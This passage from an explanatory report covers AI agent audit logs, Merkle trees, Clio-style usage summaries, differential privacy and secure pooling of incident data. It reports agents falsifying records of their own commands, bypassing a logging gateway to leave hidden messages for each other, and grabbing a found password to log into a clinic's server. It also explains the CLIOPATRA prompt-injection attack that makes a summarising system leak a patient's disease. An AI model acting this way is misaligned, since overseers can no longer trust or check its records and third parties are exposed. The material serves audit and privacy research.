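Certificate Transparency has used Merkle trees in this way for years. Certificate authorities issue the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. In response, engineers designed public certificate logs that anyone can search, so site owners can look for certificates they never requested. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed promise to add it, usually within 24 hours. Major browsers reject certificates without promises from at least two logs.

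An authority can issue a certificate without logging it, but browsers that require logging will reject it, so the certificate logs are nearly complete. An AI developer faces no similar obstacle to leaving a session out of its own log, because its agents' commands work whether or not the session is logged.

In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz (2026) used an automated proof tool to check whether the evidence from Certificate Transparency would always identify everyone responsible for a false certificate, and nobody innocent. In the basic design, it does so only if the log's operator is honest, since an operator can promise to add a certificate and then leave it out. A browser could catch this by asking for an inclusion proof, but the request would reveal to the operator which site the user was visiting, and none of the browsers Treitz examined asks for one.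 Instead, Chrome users who opt in send Google some of the promises they have received, and Google checks whether the logs contain the promised certificates. Treitz shows that this removes the need to trust the log operators, while another proposal, in which participants exchange the roots they have seen, does not.

Someone also has to read the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the network company Cloudflare. Fina said they were for internal tests. The certificates were in public logs, and Cloudflare runs its own logs and a service that warns customers about such certificates, but it missed them until outsiders drew attention to them in September 2025. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains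 that its alerts did not work for numerical addresses, that it had too many certificates to review by hand, and that it had turned alerts off for some of its own domains because they produced so much noise. Cloudflare also mishandled the first two outside reports. It called the detection lucky, since most software that connects to 1.1.1.1 does not require certificates to be logged, and Fina could have left these out of the logs.

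### Opening one record and sealing the rest

AI agents' records are far more sensitive than those of certificate authorities, so agent logs can't simply be public. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that keeps the content private and publishes only roots. For each action, a recorder between the agent and its tools writes an entry covering what the agent proposed, which safeguards checked it, who approved it, what ran and what changed. The entry also identifies the material the agent had retrieved, the code versions and any other agent that requested the action.

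The recorder encrypts this content and stores it separately. The log holds only a hash of the content and a few facts in plain text, such as the time and the name of the tool. The system derives a key for each batch of entries from a master secret, and a key for each entry from the batch key. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand gets three keys, decrypts those entries and checks their hashes against the published root. Entry keys do not reveal the batch key, so the auditor cannot read the other 997. The developer can also delete the content of an old entry without invalidating the log.

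Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that this works only when the audit is cooperative. A court that obtained the batch key could open every entry in the batch. The log also contains a hash of the content itself, so an auditor who could predict most of an entry could test guesses about the rest, unless the developer added a salt. A published root does not oblige anyone to hand over an entry. If the developer loses the content, or says it has, the root proves only that an entry existed.

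The recorder also leaves out the model's written reasoning, because its form varies between models, it may contain private or proprietary material, and some providers may forbid customers from recording it. So the entries would show that Ines's agent tried to log in, but not why.

People may want to know when someone opens a record about them. *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) describes a system called VAMS, designed for cases such as police requests for phone records. Each request goes into a log that nobody can alter, under a label that changes every time. The person concerned can work out the labels and find every request about them, while other people cannot tell which entries belong together. Encryption lets only that person and the official auditors read the contents. A similar log would let Ines check, without asking her employer,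 whether anyone had opened her transcript.

VAMS also lets the public check an auditor's statistics without seeing the underlying records. For example, to report how many of N requests were urgent, the auditor publishes three anonymous slips for each request. Two of the three are marked "urgent" if the request was urgent, and otherwise only one is. If S slips are marked in total, the number of urgent requests is S − N. People can confirm that the published set includes their own slips, and anyone can redo the sum. Sums about combinations of facts are only approximate, and the privacy risk grows as each slip carries more facts. Among 1,000 people, slips with more than ten facts would give someone who already knew one of a person's slips a better than 0.01% chance of finding the other two.

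Two prototypes on modest rented computers handled 40 and 102 requests a second. British authorities made about 750,000 requests for communications data a year at the time, or roughly one every nine seconds during working hours, so both prototypes would have been fast enough.

### What tamper-evident logging costs

In Agent Flight Recorder each entry contains the hash of the one before, and the recorder builds a Merkle tree over each batch. It then hashes the root of the tree together with the value from the previous batch:

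Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

where Mₜ is the root for batch t. The recorder writes Rₜ, which is 32 bytes long, to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain and no single company can edit. Everyone sees the same ledger, so the developer can't show different roots to different people. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested each layer by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different points:

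| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The percentages show how often the system detected the tampering. The chain did not detect changes to the last entry because there was no later entry to check it against. Only a published root revealed a second version of the log.

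To record a typical action, the full system took about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes of storage, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Preparing a root for publication took around 30 milliseconds per batch, which a working system could do in the background. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, publishing the roots for 100,000 actions in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheap secondary network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. Smaller batches cost more but leave less time for tampering. If an agent acts once a second, an intruder who takes over the machine can rewrite up to 100 seconds of unpublished entries with batches of 100, or ten seconds with batches of ten. Nobody can trust entries recorded after the takeover either.

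Most of these tests used artificial data, with only 38 actions from real coding agents, but the costs are so low that even a large error would hardly matter. An AI developer may not need the blockchain, which lets strangers settle a dispute without having agreed in advance on whose log to trust. A developer and its regulator could easily choose an auditor in advance, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a witnessed log or a timestamping service may then be cheaper and simpler.

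*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) examines a tradeoff that these figures omit. A system that lets an action go ahead before saving its record to disk can lose the record in a crash, but saving first delays every action. Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, checks each request against a policy and returns a signed receipt. The receipt contains a commitment to the record and its number in the log, and states whether the record had reached the disk. The receipt holder can later challenge the operator to produce the matching entry and an inclusion proof.

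With four programs sending requests at once, the prototype's median delay was 0.14 milliseconds when it did not wait for the disk and 16 milliseconds when it did. Waiting also cut throughput from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. Adding more programs only lengthened the queue, because one process has to assign the numbers in order. At 240 requests a second, one such machine could in principle handle nearly 21 million requests a day, or more than 300,000 sessions like Ines's, which had 62 tool calls.

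Those figures come from a single computer and one simple policy. According to Beshane, the receipts show that the holder of a key signed a statement, not that the model or the policy check ran as described. The system also relies on the program making the request to report the time and the user's identity correctly. An operator could roll the whole log back to an earlier valid version, or keep two versions, unless someone outside compared roots. An earlier paper on RuntimeGuard-AI promised more advanced cryptographic proofs, but Beshane removed them because the released prototype did not achieve the performance reported in that paper.

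### Events that nobody recorded

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly say that completeness is not one of their goals. Suppose the firewall blocks the agent's login at 22:31 but writes no entry. The next entry links directly to the one before 22:31, the tree has seven leaves instead of eight, and every witness signs the root. Every proof the clinics received would be valid, but nobody could give them one for the missing event. The log would also protect a false entry as well as a true one, so hashing the transcripts that OpenAI's agents had falsified would have preserved the false versions.

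Numbering the entries helps a little, because a gap exposes an entry that someone deleted after it was numbered. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 will not restart from a log with a gap in its numbers, and it stops if it fails to write a record, so that it never has to skip one. Numbering does not reveal an event that never reached the recorder, and a dishonest operator could renumber any entries it had not yet published. Receipts make renumbering riskier because someone else holds the old number. But when a developer's own staff use its models, the program holding the receipt usually belongs to the developer too.

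The agent should at least be unable to tamper with the recorder. A common approach is to send every tool call through a gateway that the agent can't alter. The gateway also holds the passwords, so the agent can't act without it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking each call as the agent makes it instead of giving the agent broad permission at the start. A gateway could also refuse to forward a call until it had saved the record, much as some browsers reject certificates that haven't been logged.

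However, an agent that bypasses the gateway, as OpenAI's agents did through Artifactory, leaves no entry in its log. Ines's agent found a password on its own, so a gateway that controlled only the passwords given to the gateway would not have stopped it. A separate firewall caught the attempt, and comparing the two systems' records would have revealed the missing entry.

The company can still tamper with a gateway that the agent cannot reach. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, hardware that could let outsiders verify that it was running the published code, but they have not built this. Such a setup would make it harder for the developer to secretly switch off recording, but it would not reveal a second route that bypassed the gateway.

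Another approach is to compare the log with records that the developer does not control, such as computing bills. If the log accounts for 900,000 processor-hours in a month and the cloud provider billed for a million, an auditor can ask about the other 100,000. Crashed jobs and idle machines might explain much of the difference, so the comparison would mainly help find large omissions, such as weeks of unlogged testing. It would not reveal a missing login attempt, which uses almost no computing. The comparison is also less independent when developers own their data centres, because they keep the usage figures themselves.

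The other party's records of an event allow a more precise check. VAMS depends on such records, since the phone company is supposed to answer only requests in the log. Hicks and colleagues have to assume that the police and the phone company do not collude, because together they could bypass the log. That assumption is hard to justify for internal use, where the researcher who wants a transcript and the team that stores it work for the same employer. It is more reasonable when an agent deals with another organisation. In Agent Flight Recorder, an agent acting on a request from another company's agent records the hash of the matching entry in that company's log. If the other log has no such entry, the auditor knows that one of the two logs is wrong.

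The clinics could have used this check only if the attack had succeeded. If their server had accepted the password, it would probably have recorded the login, and the clinics could have asked the developer for the matching entry. But the firewall stopped the connection before it reached them, so they have no record to compare with the developer's. The developer may hold the only record of near misses like this one.

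## How much do summaries and statistics still reveal?

A developer that doesn't want to disclose individual log entries can publish summaries or statistics instead. Outsiders then learn roughly what happened across thousands of sessions without seeing any one user's transcript. But a summary can repeat a detail from a single session, and published counts can let readers work out a number that the developer meant to withhold. The methods that best prevent these leaks also tend to hide rare events, and most of the incidents that auditors look for are rare.

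### How Clio works

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its Claude models without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a series of steps:

1. Extraction. A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Ines's session might become "the user asks for a repair to file-upload code". Ordinary software fills in simpler facts, such as the number of turns.
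2. Clustering. Another program converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar answers have similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts them into groups.
3. Removing small clusters. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. Summarising. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
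5. Checking. A model grades each description for privacy from 1 (worst) to 5, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2.

Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a few dozen broad categories and work down to thousands of narrow ones. In 2024, running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues tested that version on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right one of 20 broad categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final clusters, even though the team counted as private anything that would identify a village of 100 people. No one was trying to make Clio leak private data in any of these tests.

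In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders design studies with the tool, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote their own questions and received grouped answers from about 250,000 conversations, without seeing any of the conversations (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). METR's sample came from coding sessions, which makes it the closest of the three to an internal log, although the users were consumers rather than Anthropic's staff.

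The researchers could not easily tell when a cluster was wrong, because they could not read the conversations in it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however trivial. Descriptions also tend to exaggerate, so a correct answer given without hedging may be described as "overconfidence". Anthropic tells researchers not to use these clusters to estimate how common a harm is, and notes that the accuracy figures from 2024 apply to the topics of conversations, not to judgements about how a model behaved. An auditor of internal logs would mostly want such judgements, so the 94% accuracy figure offers little reassurance.

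### Leaks by accident and by design

Descriptions that quote people can accidentally reveal personal information. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested this on 3,000 short, generated conversations covering 24 topics. Each conversation had a 60% chance of containing a planted string, such as an invented email address or phone number. A program sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Planted strings appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings leaked, but with real data each could have identified someone.

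Mehta then published only clusters of at least 25 conversations, and used a filter to remove anything in the descriptions that looked like an email address, a phone number or a planted string. Nothing leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The filter's task was easy because it had patterns for the very strings it needed to catch. Mehta did not test the two defences separately, so it is unclear how much the minimum size contributed. The 96% figure is also weak evidence about Clio, which paraphrases conversations instead of quoting them.

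Paraphrasing is a weaker defence against somebody who can plant conversations. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built their own copy of Clio and tried to make it reveal a particular person's disease. They assume the attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of possible diseases. The attacker also knows which models Clio uses and the minimum cluster size. The attacker can open accounts, submit chats and read the published descriptions, but can't read anyone else's chats.

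Suppose the minimum cluster size is 50. The attacker submits 49 copies of a chat that mentions the target's known details, so that Clio will probably group them with the target's own chat. If it does, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description of it. If not, Clio discards the 49 copies. Each copy also contains hidden instructions (prompt injection) that tell the extraction model to leave the text unchanged and the summarising model to include the target's medical details. The attacker then searches the published descriptions for the known details and finds the target's disease.

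Annamalai and colleagues tried this on 100 invented patients, mixing each patient's chat with 1,000 real ones from WildChat, a public dataset. As a baseline, they asked a Claude model to guess each disease from the known details alone, and it was right 22% of the time. They ran the copy of Clio on four families of models:

| Models running Clio | Correct, using a text search | Correct, using a model to read the descriptions | Targets for whom a cautious attacker answers | Cautious answers that are correct |
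|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

When the attack fails, the attacker in the first two columns of results falls back on the baseline guess, while the cautious attacker makes no guess. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from the cautious attack on Qwen, a family of models for which nobody had adapted Clio's instructions. On Claude, for which Anthropic wrote them, the figure is 17%. In a larger set of 100,000 chats, with an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious attack on Claude worked for only 2% of targets. But every guess it made was correct, so the low average does little to help the people in that 2%.

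Each of Clio's layers failed in some cases. Even before the attack, Claude's extraction model left the disease in 49% of its answers and the gender in 53%. The attacker met the minimum cluster size by supplying the other 49 chats. The size rule also helped the attacker, because publication showed that the target's chat was probably in the cluster. Annamalai and colleagues tested the final privacy check separately, on 163 descriptions from which they had extracted a disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the top score, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common information.

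The attack also worked on secrets in code. It recovered the access key in 56 of 100 requests to build an app, each of which contained a key. These requests were unusually vulnerable because they asked for the key to appear exactly as written. Still, they are the closest tested case to the clinics' password in Ines's transcript.

Anthropic and Annamalai and colleagues disagree about how much this matters in practice. Before releasing the results of its pilot, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from them, and the team could not. The team did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially in response. Anthropic considers planted chats possible but impractical, because an attacker would not know when it would sample conversations or what the researchers were asking, and the planted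 chats would have to be randomly selected from an enormous volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design beforehand, and that malicious users already send Claude huge numbers of conversations.

For public traffic, the sharp fall in success at 100,000 chats supports Anthropic's view. But an internal log may be much smaller, and agents write a large part of it. Agents that falsify records of their own commands, as OpenAI's agents did, could also write instructions aimed at the model that summarises those records.

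### Differential privacy

Numbers can reveal private information, as text can. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% showed medium. Clio suppresses the remaining category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that one user was highly frustrated. Similarly, someone with two versions of a count, one that includes Ines's session and one that doesn't, could subtract one from the other and learn whether the firewall blocked her agent.

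Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn in this way. It requires the publisher to add randomness, so that the results would look much the same whether or not any particular record was in the data. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, state the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ only in that one of them has an extra record. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

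Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the limit. When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so including Ines's session can make any published result at most 11% more likely. When ε is 1, including her session can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely. The second parameter, δ (delta), is a small allowance for exceptions, often around one in a million. Many procedures don't need it.

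Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 50% chance that Ines's session is in the log. If δ is zero, a published result can raise that estimate to at most about 52.5% when ε is 0.1, 73% when ε is 1, and 99% when ε is 5. These are worst cases, and a real attacker may learn much less.

The simplest way to protect a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. Suppose that the developer wants to publish the number of sessions in which the firewall blocked a connection. Adding or removing one session changes that number by at most one. The developer adds a random amount x, drawn with probability density

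(ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|)

If the true count moves by one, the density at any published value changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The typical error (the standard deviation) is √2/ε, whatever the size of the count:

| True count | ε = 1, typical error 1.4 | ε = 0.1, typical error 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Error is about half the count | Error is nearly five times the count |
| 3,000 | Error is about 0.05% | Error is about 0.5% |

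A count of 3,000 is useful whether ε is 1 or 0.1. A weekly count of 3 blocked connections is still useful when ε is 1, but when ε is 0.1 it has a 37% chance of being reported as zero or less. A week with no blocked connections would have the same chance of being reported as three or more, so a reader could not reliably tell the two weeks apart.

Nothing a reader does with a published result can weaken the guarantee. It also holds when a developer publishes several results from the same records, but it becomes weaker because their values of ε add up. Two counts with an ε of 0.1 each have a combined ε of 0.2. People call ε a privacy budget because the total has to be limited. Without a limit, an analyst could ask the same question a thousand times and average out the noise.

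### Urania and what it loses

Urania, developed by Google researchers, adds this kind of noise to a pipeline like Clio's. It chooses cluster centres with a differentially private version of k-means and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It then adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. A model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and passes only the most frequent keywords to another model, which writes the cluster's description.

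The model that writes the description never receives a conversation, so planted text can't instruct it to reveal one. An attacker can still add conversations, but the guarantee protects the target's record whatever else is in the data. The developer still holds the raw conversations, although Google has also run such analyses inside protected hardware.

This protection removes a lot of detail from the summaries. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on public chat data and measured what share of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The share was 91% with no noise. It was 72% at their loosest privacy setting and 8% at their strictest, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the first small step towards more privacy removed 11% of the clusters and more than a third of the topic coverage, probably because the noisy algorithm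 put many cluster centres where there were few conversations.

Even the strictest of these settings was fairly loose, with a total ε of 5 (2 for the clustering and 1 each for the keyword counts, the cluster sizes and the choice of the keyword list). The loosest had a total of 17, which in principle would let one conversation make a result 24 million times as likely.

*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) emphasises that AI judges preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones up to 70% of the time. But when a judge scored the summaries separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so the judges were choosing between poor summaries. An attack designed to detect whether a particular conversation was in the data scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private version. Guessing would score 0.5, so the attack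 was too weak to show much about either system.

Annamalai and colleagues' stronger attack gives a better comparison. When they ran Urania on Claude models with ε at 25, the cautious attacker's answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description, so the attacker could no longer trust it. With ε at 50, the share of right answers rose to 65%. Both ε values are far too large for the formal guarantee to mean much, and the researchers chose them only for comparison with Clio's privacy check.

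Google's researchers have since developed a method that works better under strict privacy settings. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) uses keywords instead of embeddings. A model extracts keywords from each document, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps only the common ones. Another model then proposes topics based on those keywords. In tests with ε as low as 0.1, Urania had trouble producing a reasonable number of clusters or describing them well, while Calliope's topics only became broader. Calliope costs more, at about $175 for a dataset of a million short texts, compared with $40 for Urania.

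If noise lifts an empty cluster over the size threshold, Urania describes it using random keywords. If no keyword is common enough to be kept, Calliope's model proposes topics from its general knowledge. With either system, an auditor might therefore get a list of topics for a developer's internal log that looks plausible but contains nothing from the log.

The approach works best on very large datasets. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini, Google's chatbot. They kept the total ε at or below 0.04 and left out clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. They still published about 800 clusters, with figures on how often people asked for features such as particular lighting. The noise prevented precise comparisons of users'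 language, but they could report that nearly 80% of the conversations about social media trends involved pictures of people.

### Protecting a session, a person or a company

The guarantee in that study applies to each conversation rather than to each person. If someone had 25 conversations in the sample, the limit for all of them together would be 25 × 0.04, or 1. The Urania and Calliope teams both tested this per-conversation guarantee and left protecting a person's whole history to future work.

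To protect a larger unit, a publisher has to add more noise, because removing that unit can change the count by more. Suppose that each engineer at Ines's company runs at most 50 sessions a week, and the whole company runs at most 4,100:

| What the guarantee protects | Most it can change a count of sessions | Typical error, ε = 1 | Typical error, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 1 | 1.4 | 14 |
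| One engineer | 50 | 71 | 710 |
| One company | 4,100 | 5,800 | 58,000 |

Ines would want the second row, because a guarantee for each session would still let a reader learn something from her sessions combined. Her employer might want the third, to hide how heavily it uses an unreleased model. But when the error is larger than the company's entire weekly usage, the count is useless unless many companies contribute to it.

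Counting something different can sometimes avoid the extra noise. If the developer counts engineers who had at least one blocked connection, instead of counting sessions, each engineer changes the total by at most one, and the typical error at ε = 1 returns to 1.4. An industry exchange could likewise count companies that had at least one incident. But there are only a few leading developers, and an error of 1.4 is large when the true count must be between zero and five.

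### Rare events

Minimum cluster sizes and noise both hide whatever appears in only a few records, as incidents usually do. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. If one session in 10,000 involves scheming, as Apollo Research guesses, a sample the size of METR's would contain about 25 cases. A minimum cluster size of 50 would hide them all, even if Clio put them in the same cluster. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so the cases might end up under a description of something else. Raising the minimum, as Anthropic plans to do to protect users, would hide more incidents.

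Calliope's noisy keyword counts have a similar effect. If each session contributes one keyword and δ is one in a million, a keyword must appear in about 15 sessions to have an even chance of being kept when ε is 1, and in more than 100 when ε is 0.1. If three agents tried stolen passwords, the list of topics would not show it.

When Anthropic's staff use Clio to investigate misuse, they turn off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised people can trace the results back to individual accounts. Outsiders who receive only the protected version get less information than Anthropic's own investigators thought they needed.

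Summaries are more useful for incidents that involve many sessions. Clio once found a large group of accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a spam operation. OpenAI's message board might have shown up in the same way. A summary would have left out the first note, but once agents had left thousands of notes in a package service, the cluster would have been hard to miss, provided the system counted the agents as separate accounts.

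For rarer events, an auditor can do better by choosing a question in advance. If the developer publishes the number of sessions with a blocked connection at ε = 1, the typical error is 1.4 whether the log holds a thousand sessions or a million. If there were three such sessions, the published count would have only a 2.5% chance of being zero or less. But this works only for problems that somebody has thought to count, and before May nobody at OpenAI would have asked how many agents were using Artifactory to leave messages. Each question also uses up some of the privacy budget. If the developer adds the noise itself, it could choose a convenient value, and an auditor who saw a zero couldn't tell whether it had done so.

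Combining several companies' records would make small counts easier to detect. If ten developers each had three sessions with a blocked connection, the total of 30 would have a 2.5% chance of coming out as zero or less after noise is added, even with ε at 0.1. But in the simplest arrangement, whoever adds up the figures sees every company's count before adding the noise.

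## Can records be pooled so that no single party can read them?

Ten developers can compute the total number of connections they blocked while keeping each developer's figure secret, even from whoever does the adding. Newer methods can do something similar with whole transcripts. The four designs below differ in what each party sees, whom the participants have to trust, and what happens if some of those parties secretly work together.

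| Design | What each party sees | Whom participants must trust | What colluders could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split each figure into pieces and add the pieces | Random-looking pieces, then the total | Enough of the others not to compare notes | If all but one company collude, the last company's figure |
| Process encrypted records on protected hardware | The operator sees encrypted records and the published result | The chip maker, and whoever checked the code | The chip maker and the operator together could read every record |
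| Send an approved question to the records | The holder sees the question, and the asker sees the answer | The holder, to supply the real records | A holder and its chip maker could read questions meant to be secret |
| Seal reports until a condition is met | Nobody reads a report until enough keyholders agree or a second report matches | The keyholders | Enough keyholders could open a report early |

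### Adding numbers that nobody shows

*Secret sharing* means splitting a value into pieces so that too few pieces reveal nothing about it. Suppose that three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, had 4, 9 and 2 incidents last quarter. They agree to keep only the last three digits of every sum. Alder picks two random numbers between 0 and 999, say 312 and 845. It then chooses a third, 847, so that the three add up to 2,004, which ends in 004. Alder keeps the first piece, sends the second to Birch and sends the third to Cedar. The others do the same with their own counts:

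| | Piece for Alder | Piece for Birch | Piece for Cedar | Last three digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's count, 4 | 312 | 845 | 847 | 004 |
| Birch's count, 9 | 630 | 118 | 261 | 009 |
| Cedar's count, 2 | 977 | 503 | 522 | 002 |
| Column total | 919 | 466 | 630 | 015 |

Each company adds up the pieces it holds and announces only the last three digits of the sum. The announced numbers, 919, 466 and 630, add up to 2,015. The last three digits of that total are 015, so there were 15 incidents in all. Birch has seen one of Alder's pieces, 845, but Alder could have drawn that number whatever its count was.

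If Alder and Birch share their counts, they can subtract them from the total, 15 − 4 − 9, and learn that Cedar had 2 incidents. Better cryptography can't prevent this, because anyone who knows the total and every count but one can work out the last. With ten companies, nine would have to collude, but with only three, the total itself needs protection, such as the random noise that differential privacy requires. If the published total had a typical error of 1.4, Alder and Birch could only estimate Cedar's count to within an incident or two.

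The companies could instead send their pieces to outside servers. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that split people's data among servers belonging to separate organisations. Cedar would then have less to fear from its rivals and more from the server operators, who could secretly agree to combine their pieces and reconstruct every company's count.

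This is an example of *secure multi-party computation*, in which several parties compute a result from private inputs and learn only what the result implies. Addition is easy, but more complicated calculations require the parties to exchange many messages. Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues say in *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) that this usually limits such systems to three or four parties. Homomorphic encryption, an alternative, lets one machine calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. It needs less communication but much more computing.

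These methods do not check whether the inputs are true. If Alder had nine incidents and entered four, the total would be wrong and nobody could trace the error to Alder.

### What MIT learned from pooled security incidents

*SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) applied secure computation to a problem much like AI incident reporting. Companies rarely share details of cyberattacks, because they fear for their reputations and do not want competitors to learn about their defences. The MIT team asked large firms which of 171 standard security measures they used, how much attacks had cost them over two years, and which failed defence led to each loss.

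The firms encrypted their answers and sent them to a central server, which added them up without being able to read them. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* explains that decrypting anything required every firm's key, and each firm agreed to use its key only on the final result. According to Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, staff had to enter the data by hand on computers with no network connection, and the system could only count and add.

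Even so, the totals were informative. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* lists three kinds of failure that each cost the group more than $1 million: failing to stop malicious software, communication through unauthorised ports (network entrances that should have been closed), and poor management of security logs. Yet every firm said that it blocked unauthorised ports. Data on defences alone would have suggested that the problem was solved, but SCRAM also collected data on losses. AI developers may likewise all truthfully report that they monitor their agents, but pooling the number of incidents that their monitoring missed could show how often it fails.

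Accounts of the pilot differ on its size. MIT News reports seven companies and 50 incidents. Vumetric's *MIT scientists unveil cybersecurity aggregation platform to gauge effective measures* (2020) also mentions seven companies, but says the comparison of defences covered six firms and the analysis of losses covered 49 incidents. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues report that one firm had formatted its data wrongly, which might explain why the comparison left out a firm, though they do not make that connection.

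*Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, describes each firm's submission as an encrypted spreadsheet. The system adds the number in each cell to the numbers in the same cell of every other firm's spreadsheet. If a firm enters its losses one row too low, they go into the wrong total, and the researchers can't open the spreadsheet to find the error. In a later run with 25 firms, software therefore checked each submission before the firm could upload it. The firms also sorted their incidents into five bands by cost, so the results showed the distribution of losses as well as their total.

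A check before upload can catch a blank cell or a misplaced column, but not a firm that enters figures in thousands of dollars when the others use dollars, or one that defines what to count differently. AI developers would be especially prone to using different definitions. If one reported only events that caused harm and another included every blocked login, their combined total would mean very little, and nobody could separate the two counts afterwards. The developers would have to agree on definitions, and preferably practise on invented incidents, before encrypting any data.

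SCRAM also depended on its central coordinator, which handled both the keys and the data. The coordinator could not read a submission by itself, but a firm that helps to decrypt a result needs some way to check that it is really the total and not a single rival's figures mislabeled. Because decryption required every firm's key, one firm that lost its key or changed its mind could also leave the others without a result.

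In a small group, even totals can reveal information about individual firms. The SCRAM team acknowledged that one unusually large loss could stand out, and wanted more incidents partly for this reason. Help Net Security reports that many of the firms approached wanted to see the first results before contributing data. Some organisations beyond the 25 firms did take part later. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a SCRAM survey of local governments with 84 responses. There are far fewer leading AI developers than that, so a joint total would protect each of them less.

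### Following one record through protected hardware

Adding encrypted numbers works for counts, but someone has to read the transcripts first to determine what to count. A *trusted execution environment*, also called a secure enclave, is hardware that runs known code on data that the machine's operator can't read. The code can include a language model that sorts transcripts into categories without revealing them to the operator.

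Google uses such a system in Recorder, a voice-recording app for its Pixel phones. Tandon, in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, gives the example of somebody who records a reminder to call an insurance office, mentioning a client's name, policy number, phone number and address. The app's developers want to know what people use it for, but have no need to see any of these details. If the user has turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone", the note might go through these steps:

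1. Encryption. The phone obtains an encryption key from a key service that itself runs in an enclave. It checks that the service's code appears in a public transparency log, so that Google can't give one phone a different version, and then encrypts the note.
2. Permission. The phone attaches a list of the processing steps it will allow. The list identifies the exact programs, their order, the amount of noise and how many times Google may use the note. The phone uploads the encrypted note and list to ordinary storage.
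3. Unlocking. When a program asks to read the note, the key service checks cryptographic evidence of what that program is and where it is running. It releases the key only to a program on the phone's list.
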